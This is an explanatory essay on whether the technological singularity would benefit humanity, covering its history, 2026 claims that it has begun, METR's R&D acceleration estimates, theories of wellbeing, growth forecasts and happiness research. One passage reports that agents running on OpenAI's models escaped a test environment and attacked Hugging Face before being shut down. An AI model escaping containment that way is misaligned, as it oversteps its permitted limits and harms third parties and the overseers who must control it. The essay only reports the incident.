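# Would the singularity be good or bad for humanity?

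## What is the singularity, and what is being judged good or bad?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change so fast and deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Mathematicians were discussing something like it in the 1950s. A science-fiction writer made the name popular, academic philosophers came to the subject late, and by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were claiming that it had started. Some people who take the idea seriously expect it to end disease and poverty. Others expect human extinction, or a comfortable life in which people have little left to do and little say over what happens to them.

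### From von Neumann to Chalmers

In astrophysics, a singularity is a point where gravity is so strong that the equations for spacetime stop making sense. The newsletter Telling the Future compares it to dividing by zero. Light cannot escape from close to that point, so nobody outside can see what happens there. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. In 1958, his colleague Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account of the remark does not mention thinking machines.

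In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations leave out this condition, but much of the present disagreement over whether the singularity would be good or bad is about whether it would be met.

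The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted the word "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece and popularized it in a 1993 essay, where he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought they would end the human era and might cause human extinction. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was more optimistic and gave more precise dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045.

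In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that a critic can see which one to deny. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, a more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each premise also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", because a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban could stop the sequence.

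Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The last premise contains Good's loop, and is open to doubt because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more. Many technologies have followed an S-shaped curve, improving steeply at first and then hardly at all. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. Chalmers adopts this assumption for simplicity and admits that others may reject it.

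Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without needing to become more intelligent. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule this out. But human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits of speed or intelligence, so machines could go far beyond human levels before reaching any limit.

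### Three meanings of one word

These writers describe different things. Von Neumann meant accelerating change. Good meant a mechanism in which machines design better machines. Vinge, in the line about discarded models, meant a point beyond which prediction fails. Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity". He sets aside a loose sense, which covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. It is clearer to call the mechanism an "intelligence explosion" and keep "singularity" for the period of upheaval it might cause.

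The three ideas don't necessarily go together. Kurzweil predicts dates by extending trends in technical progress decades ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. An intelligence explosion could also take place inside a few laboratories while life outside stayed much the same. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that companies would still have to reorganise their work, governments would have to build up expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

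Few writers take the horizon literally. If it were literal, nobody could foresee anything beyond it, so nobody could judge whether the singularity would be good or bad. Chalmers, for example, lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible gains and the end of the human race among the possible dangers. We can compare such futures without knowing which will happen.

### Has it begun?

In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Elon Musk agreed that it had arrived. A year earlier, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had argued that the change would be gradual, with each new machine ability becoming routine. That makes his claim that the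 singularity has begun difficult to test, because any new product can count as evidence for it, while daily life continuing to look normal doesn't count against it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more definite in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund that October. He argued that the singularity began in 2026 and that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). His evidence is that AI systems have contributed core insights to proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, helped design drugs now in trials, and begun to operate laboratory equipment. These are signs of acceleration, but they are weaker evidence about whether machines can yet carry on Good's loop. Clark also concedes that he is helping to cause the events he describes.

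In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through the definitions one by one. He observes that people can still switch the systems off, that nobody has merged with a computer, and that no machine comes near Good's standard of surpassing any human at everything. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also reject the claim that we have reached the singularity. The University of Sydney's summary of their case, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), rejects it because AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

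Altman spoke days after OpenAI had disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not think the incident was conclusive. The agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

The sceptics' most important factual point is that AI research depends on people. In August, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing on which new models depend. In September, Anthropic announced that, by its own measurement, its model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

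An outside estimate followed in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and employees. They found that scores on the company's capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or roughly two years' progress in one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes both figures from the assessment. Allowing for doubts about the index itself, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

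METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. But the researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could quicken further.

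These numbers are uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does not accept payment for its work, which is slightly reassuring. If the assessment is right, it describes an early stage of Good's feedback loop, with people still involved. Doubling the rate of progress is a large change, but it would become an explosion only if the gains kept producing further gains, and one year at one company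 cannot show whether they will.

### The transition, the world after it, and the days people spend there

Altman used "hugely positive" to describe the world he expects. When Jackson replied that the important thing was to stay in control, he was talking about how to get there. Both could be right, and much of the argument over the singularity consists of exchanges like this one, in which one person is judging the outcome and the other the way to reach it.

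The transition is the years in which machines overtake people. Judging it means asking who loses work, whether companies race each other, and how much damage badly controlled systems do. *Telling the Future* focuses mainly on this period, and warns less about the singularity itself than about the forces that could tear society apart before it arrives.

Other questions concern the world after the transition: whether humanity still exists, who or what holds power, and whether people can correct a mistake. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had these questions in mind when he wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

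The question also covers daily life in that world, meaning what people do all day and how it goes for them.

Judging one of these good or bad doesn't settle the others. A transition without a crash or a war could still leave people unable to take back control, if they had handed it over in many small, convenient steps. A terrible decade could end in a free and secure world, though that would not compensate those who died along the way. And a free and secure world might still be full of dull lives. The cures and wealth that optimists promise matter mostly for their effect on the lives people go on to lead, and extinction would leave no one to lead them. Weighing those gains against extinction requires a common measure, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

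### One future, three verdicts

In a hypothetical country some decades after the transition, machines do all the work. Nobody stays ill for long, everyone has more money than they can spend, and hardly anyone does anything difficult. If the machines stopped, no one alive could run the water supply. Is life there good?

Whether the singularity would be good or bad for humanity depends partly on what wellbeing is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of wellbeing into the three families that philosophers still use.

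Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. For them, a cure for a painful disease is clearly good, and losing a job to a machine is bad only insofar as it causes misery. To judge the imagined country, they need to know only how its people feel. If the inhabitants are content, they live very well, and their idleness doesn't matter. If they are bored and unhappy, the country has failed, but a drug that permanently lifted their mood would fix the problem.

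Many people resist that last step. Robert Nozick made the objection in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life. Hedonists can answthat people refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they already have, and that the refusal therefore doesn't settle what is good for a person.

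Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A translator who wanted to earn her living by her craft loses something when software takes the work, even if she stays cheerful. On this view, whether the imagined country is good depends on the inhabitant. It suits someone who always wanted to fish and see his grandchildren, but not someone who wanted other people to need her. The theory runs into difficulty if the machines also shape what people want, since people who have learned to want only what they receive will be perfectly satisfied. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if well informed and free of manipulation. Applying that version means guessing what these people would want if they had seen another way of living.

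The third family of theories holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. An objective-list theorist can therefore count it as a loss if nobody learns to do anything hard, even if nobody complains. The imagined country does well on health and could do well on friendship. It does badly on achievement, and on autonomy too if the inhabitants can no longer refuse what the machines arrange. How badly depends on how much weight each item gets. The theory is open to objection here, because someone has to draw up the list, and a contented inhabitant may fairly ask why a philosopher's list should overrule her own view of her life. The list theorist's doubts about the imagined country are mostly about what Nick Bostrom calls the "post-instrumental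 condition", in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

### Whose lives count, and what an existential risk is

The discussion so far has considered only the country's inhabitants, who already exist. Any judgement of the singularity must also consider people who may never exist, because humanity could go extinct.

On the person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse according to how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction next year would be a catastrophe because it would kill everyone now alive, but the billions who would then never be born would lose nothing. A cure for ageing that arrives in time for people already old matters a great deal on this view. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. Someone who holds this view may accept a long delay to the cure to slightly reduce the chance of extinction,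 because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

The person-affecting view is hard to apply to a change as deep as the singularity, which would alter who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed without the singularity. Strictly applied, the view then gives very little basis for judging whether the singularity was good or bad for those people, even if their lives are wretched, because otherwise they would never have lived. Most philosophers find that hard to accept. Defenders usually respond by adding a separate reason not to create miserable lives, which makes the view more complicated. The impersonal view has its own drawback, since it can require living people to make real sacrifices for people who may never exist.

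An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. The clearest example in this debate would be a superintelligence that killed everyone. The definition also covers outcomes that everyone survives, so it could include the imagined country. If its people could relearn how to run the waterworks, or withdraw power from the machines when they disliked the results, their dependence would be a weakness they could fix. If they could never do so, the country might already have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though everyone in it was alive and healthy. That would depend on what else its people could have become. If they were all as happy as people can be, a hedonist might see no great loss, while someone who values autonomy might see an enormous one.

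## What would people gain, and how soon?

The most detailed promises about the singularity come from people who build the technology. Kurzweil works at Google, Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. All three expect machines to take over much of scientists' work, and better health and greater wealth to follow. They disagree about the dates, and Amodei writes far more than the other two about what could delay these gains.

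### The promises and their dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when medicine would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He expected that in the 2020s, cheap tabletop machines would assemble almost any product from raw materials, and robots the size of blood cells would travel through the body, killing germs and correcting DNA.

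Some of those dates have passed. Kurzweil was nearly right that supercomputers would reach 10 quadrillion calculations a second around 2010, since Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He was wrong about the diseases and, so far, about the tabletop factories. A critic writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that Kurzweil also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, the year he turned 76. He did better at predicting how fast computers would run than what they would do for the human body, though these few results don't settle whether his next forecast is right.

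In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045 and gives new dates for medical advances. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says he expects AI to solve ageing within five to ten years by simulating biology and testing billions of molecules on computers. He also expects renewable sources to meet all energy needs by the early 2030s, which would make clean water, food and housing cheap.

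The medical forecast rests on an idea called "longevity escape velocity". Each year a person lives uses up a year of remaining life expectancy, but medical progress gives some of it back. Kurzweil thinks a person who is careful about health now gets back up to four months, for a net loss of at least eight. Once the gain reaches twelve months, remaining life expectancy stops shrinking, and beyond that it grows. Kurzweil expects careful people to reach this point between 2029 and 2035. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Kurzweil's book also raises the possibility that the first person to live to 1,000 is already alive.

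Kurzweil's four months are hard to find in the statistics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put life expectancy at birth at about 78.9 years in 2014 and 78.4 in 2023, though that period included the pandemic. His figure is difficult to check because he is talking about careful people, not the average.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects biology to make as much progress in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives as human scientists would have made in 50 to 100. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The progress he expects would prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness, and extend the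 human lifespan to about 150 years. He says the list will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

The predicted lifespan of 150 years is the weakest of these predictions. Amodei calls it "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But most of that rise, as he acknowledges, came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood. A child who survives measles may gain seventy years, while an eighty-year-old who survives cancer soon faces heart failure or dementia. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. To reach 150, people would need drugs that slow ageing itself. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but nobody has shown that any drug does this in humans.

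Amodei hopes that five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, people in poor countries will be healthier than people in rich countries are today. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a head, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's, which is around $13,000. The region's population also grows by about 2.5% a year, which brings the ten-year figure below $10,000. Even this would be a huge improvement, and faster than any large region has ever achieved.

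Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), gives almost no numbers for health or poverty. Most of his dates are for machines: systems that find new insights in 2026, robots that do physical tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. The mathematical results that Clark cites arguably bear out the 2026 prediction. Altman imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year or even a month, and robots that mine, drive and run factories to build more robots. With abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, he writes, people could in theory have anything else.

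### From a cheap idea to a longer life

If a machine could do a biologist's thinking for little more than the price of electricity, the early part of drug development would speed up much more than the rest. Researchers would have more hypotheses and better-designed experiments, but people or robots would still have to run those experiments on cells and then on animals. The few compounds that passed would be tested in human volunteers, first for safety and then for effectiveness. A regulator would then review the results, a company would build a plant to make the drug, and clinics would get it to patients.

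Kurzweil says that Moderna, with help from AI, found its Covid vaccine in two days. Amodei says that approval of the mRNA vaccines took nine months. If the design had taken no time, people would have had the vaccine two days sooner. But scientists had first spent decades working out how to use mRNA in the body, and better researchers might have done that faster.

Amodei's case depends largely on that earlier stage. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. He observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many began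 as small projects nobody thought promising. He concludes that cleverness is in short supply, and that enough of it could make such discoveries come ten times as fast. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so machines could pursue them at the same time.

This is suggestive, though the same few people may also keep succeeding because early success brings them money, staff and equipment. Amodei accepts that greater intelligence can't remove some delays. Cells grow at their own speed, and a scientist often needs the result of one experiment before planning the next, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

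He thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so halving the effect means recruiting about four times as many people. Much better drugs would need much smaller trials. But smaller trials aren't always shorter. To find out whether a pill prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until some of the people who didn't take it fall ill.

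Ageing is the extreme case, because nobody can confirm within ten years that people will live to 150. Amodei proposes using biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show how fast someone is ageing, so that researchers could test a drug in months. But a drug might improve a biomarker without lengthening anyone's life, as dyeing grey hair does. Researchers could only be sure that it lengthens life by following people for decades.

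An approved drug still has to reach people. Amodei thinks biomedicine has an unusually good record of this, and cites the eradication of smallpox. He guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could spread to the poorest countries within five to ten years. Covid vaccination went badly by that standard. At the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, according to Our World in Data. Factories, refrigerators, money, public trust and the purchasing decisions of rich governments all affected the rollout, and a better vaccine would have helped with only some of them.

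Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the cleverest humans for five to ten years. If Good's loop kept running, the machines might find ways around the slow steps, for example by simulating a human body well enough to replace most trials. Amodei also expects machines to improve themselves, but he thinks extra intelligence will help less and less once experiments and institutions limit the speed of progress. Nobody yet knows how good a simulation could be, and researchers would have to check its predictions against real patients before they could trust it.

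### The evidence from 2026

It is hard to tell from a single discovery how much AI speeds up laboratory science. Suppose biologists study a problem for years, then give their findings to a model that helps identify a new enzyme. The model may have made a real contribution, but it relied on their laboratory work, so the discovery would be poor evidence that AI can shorten those years. Finding an enzyme is also only an early step toward a treatment.

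Software offers a better test, because researchers can count what goes in and what comes out. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of when each developer used AI tools, they compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. They measured activity in commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

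Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan's summary of the study reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, meaning finished versions that users can install. IT Brew reports an even wider gap for one generation of tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to "weak links", the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI would be useless without more human effort, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At 0.25, it is still hard to replace one with the other.

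A simple formula shows how tight this limit is. Let M be machine effort and H human effort, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that they count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½M⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−⅓). If H stays the same, raising M by 180% raises output by about 24%, and raising M without limit raises it by only 26%. Giving machine effort a weight of two-thirds raises the maximum gain to 44%. The limit disappears only if machines can do the human part too.

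In one respect, software should be an easy case for AI, because programmers need no animal experiments and can copy a finished program for almost nothing. If human bottlenecks cancel most of the gain there, they could cancel more of it in medicine. The flat usage figures are less discouraging, because people have limited time for apps and a new app often just takes users from an old one. A cure for pancreatic cancer wouldn't have to compete for people's time. The study also covers tools that still needed close supervision, so it doesn't show how long the bottlenecks will last.

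### Will the economy explode?

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because of these bottlenecks. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 10% it doubles in about seven years, and at 20% in less than four.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible, a suggestion he attributes to his earlier essay. But that essay applied the figures to developing countries, which can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented, as several East Asian economies did when they grew at around 10%. The later claim is considerably bolder because a rich country has nobody to copy.

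Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the theoretical case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In an ordinary economy, investors can add factories and computers but not workers, so new machines eventually have too few people to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs, investors can buy labour too. Output then grows in proportion to capital, and the growth rate is roughly sA − d, where s is the share of income that people invest, A is the output from each unit of capital, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. With s at 25%, A at 0.4 and d at 5%, growth is 5% a year. If new ideas double A, growth rises to 15%, and machines that produce ideas would keep raising A. Erdil and Besiroglu think it plausible that world growth will accelerate roughly tenfold, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. In 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute where they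 developed the argument, released GATE, a model in which the returns from automation pay for more computing power, which automates more work.

At the low end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that generative AI would make the American economy larger than it would otherwise be, by a total of about 1.5% by 2035 and about 3.7% by 2075. This resembles a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and that the average saving on each would be about 14%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over a decade. Acemoglu took his savings from studies of early chatbots and coding assistants, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, so his figure is now mainly of historical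 interest.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti take a middle position in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, including research, and growth speeds up. But the tasks left to people limit the speedup, as in the software study, so output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060.

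Erdil and Besiroglu could accept the weak-links argument and still expect an explosion later, once machines can do the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti doubt that this will happen soon. The evidence from 2026 supports them for now, since even programming, which AI does unusually well, still depends on people at important steps, but we can infer little from it about 2040. Anyone who expects explosive growth within a few years has to explain why the remaining human steps will disappear much faster than they have so far. Faster growth would benefit humanity only to the extent that being richer improves people's lives.

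### Who would receive the gains?

A firm will not normally pay a person $30 an hour for work that a machine does equally well for $1. Today, most people get their share of economic growth through wages. If labour lost its market value, income would go to the owners of what was still scarce: chips, power stations, land, and the companies that control the best models. Cheaper goods would help people only if they still had money to buy them.

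The usual reply to worries about job loss is that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it can make sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and hire people for the rest. Amodei relies on this argument for the short term but doubts that it will hold in the long run. If a machine is thousands of times more productive than a person, the trouble of dealing with the person may outweigh the value of the work. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some job exists, not that it pays enough to live on. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in early 2026 he thought it was probably not displacing jobs yet. Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but is more confident that people will find new things to do for one another.

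Kurzweil expects a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, to make up for lost wages. He predicted that developed countries would commonly have one by the early 2030s and the whole world by the end of the 2030s, and that people would live very well on it (Axios, *Ray Kurzweil*, 2018). Amodei thinks a basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, found the remedies in Amodei's 2026 essay more valuable than its warnings (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). The remedies include better data on job losses, paying employees after their work has stopped being useful, philanthropy, and progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies. Amodei regards all of these as ways to buy time.

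Taxing AI companies alone would not pay for a comfortable basic income. Amodei imagines AI, semiconductor and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year. If a government took all of it, leaving nothing for chips or electricity, it could give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $8,800 a year, or everyone on Earth less than $400. A government that wanted to pay more would have to tax the whole economy, and what it could afford would depend on which growth forecast was right. If the American economy, now worth about $30 trillion a year, grew by 10% a year for a decade, a fifth of its output would provide about $46,000 per person. With modest growth, the same share would provide roughly half as much, and people would have far less to spare.

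Modest growth would be easier to live with if most people kept their jobs. The worst combination is heavy job losses with little growth, which could happen if machines were just good enough to replace workers but hardly any better. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Many people would need support through redistribution, but there would be little new wealth to fund it.

Governments would also have to change what they tax. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. As wages shrank, the government would have to collect more from profits, land, or consumption, while the owners of AI companies became rich enough to resist. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, that Elon Musk's already exceeds that share, and that personal fortunes could reach trillions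 of dollars. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", but the public would have less power to impose a tax if the economy no longer needed its labour.

Altman puts more emphasis on sharing the technology itself, by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Everyone would benefit greatly from having a very good doctor and tutor, but it is less clear that this access would help them earn a living. Someone who uses a superintelligence to design a house can't charge much for the design if the customer has the same superintelligence at home.

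People outside the countries where the AI companies pay tax would be in the weakest position. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job can't vote for a government that taxes Anthropic or OpenAI, as an American can, and the Philippine government may have no large AI company to tax. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. To prevent that, rich countries would have to share their gains with foreigners on a scale they have never attempted, or companies would have to sell their systems cheaply enough for poor countries to build their own industries.

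## Would more wealth, health and time make lives better?

Economists usually study whether money improves people's lives by asking them. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Between 2009 and 2019, the average answer was 6.7 in high-income countries and 4.5 in low-income countries. Because people answer by judging their lives as a whole, the question suits a desire theorist better than a hedonist, who would rather know how people feel from hour to hour.

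### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) report in *The Easterlin Paradox* that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but that a country's long-term growth rate has no significant relation to how its happiness changes. If they are right, even 20% growth a year might do little for wellbeing.

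The usual explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's and against what they are used to. If everyone's income doubles, nobody becomes richer relative to their neighbours, and the new standard of living soon feels normal. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) adds that growth can bring pollution, congestion and weaker social ties, which may cancel some of its benefits. A government could reduce pollution much more easily than it could stop people comparing themselves with each other.

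Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, rejected Easterlin's paradox. Using many more surveys than Easterlin had in 1974, they compared rich and poor people within a country, rich and poor countries, and the same country at different times. They found a similar link between income and happiness in all three comparisons, and found no income above which the link disappeared. They argued that earlier researchers had too little data to detect the link over time, and had treated a failure to find it as evidence that it didn't exist. The old surveys were also inconsistent. In one American survey, a small change in the order of the questions greatly changed reported happiness. However, Stevenson and Wolfers's own estimates of the link over time were uncertain too.

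Newer data haven't settled the argument. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) used the Gallup polls to follow about 100 countries for a decade. Happiness rose with growth in low-income countries, but they found no statistically significant effect in high-income ones. This doesn't show that the effect in rich countries was small, because before they adjusted for social conditions, their best estimate was higher for rich countries than for poor ones, though too imprecise to rule out zero. The rich-country estimate fell sharply once they adjusted for factors such as health, unemployment, social support and corruption. But if growth pays for better health, the adjusted estimate leaves out one of its benefits.

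O'Connor doubts that growth reliably raises happiness even in poor countries, and thinks that researchers who rely on short studies mistake recovery from recessions for lasting improvement. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell. O'Connor says that even the largest estimate from his work with Easterlin implies that an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. But a century of that extra growth would make a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If that estimate were right, ten extra percentage points of growth a year could produce the same gain in happiness in about a decade.

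People may also change how they use the scale. Suppose a man puts himself on step six in both 1960 and 1990. He may be no happier, because he has got used to his bigger house. Or he may be happier but rate his life more harshly, because he now knows that life can be much better. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, looked for harsher rating by comparing people's ratings of their lives at the time with later ratings of the same period from memory. After correcting for harsher rating and allowing for errors of memory, they found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They concede that no study has yet been able to separate harsher rating from people getting used to what they have, so their result depends on assuming that the way people rate their lives changed.

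### What doubling an income adds

Within a country, happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. After allowing for age, health, education and other differences between people, Oparina and colleagues found that the gain on the ladder is about 0.4 × ln(new income ÷ old income), so doubling an income adds a little under 0.3 of a step.

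| Income before | Raise | Income after | Gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.28 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 | 0.02 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.28 |

The person on $100,000 needs twenty times as much extra money to get the same benefit. If the $100,000 raise were split equally among twenty people with incomes of $5,000, each would gain 0.28 of a step. This is a strong reason to care who receives the wealth that AI creates, and it also limits how much danger a rich country could reasonably accept to become richer. To gain one full step, a person would need about twelve times her present income, which would take about 126 years if her income grew at 2% a year and about 14 years at 20%.

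These figures are rough. Only 1% of the people in the sample had incomes above $75,000, so the lower two rows of the table extend the curve beyond most of the data. The curve also comes from comparing different people. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same people over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, the effect of income was only a quarter to a half as large as when they compared different people in the same surveys.

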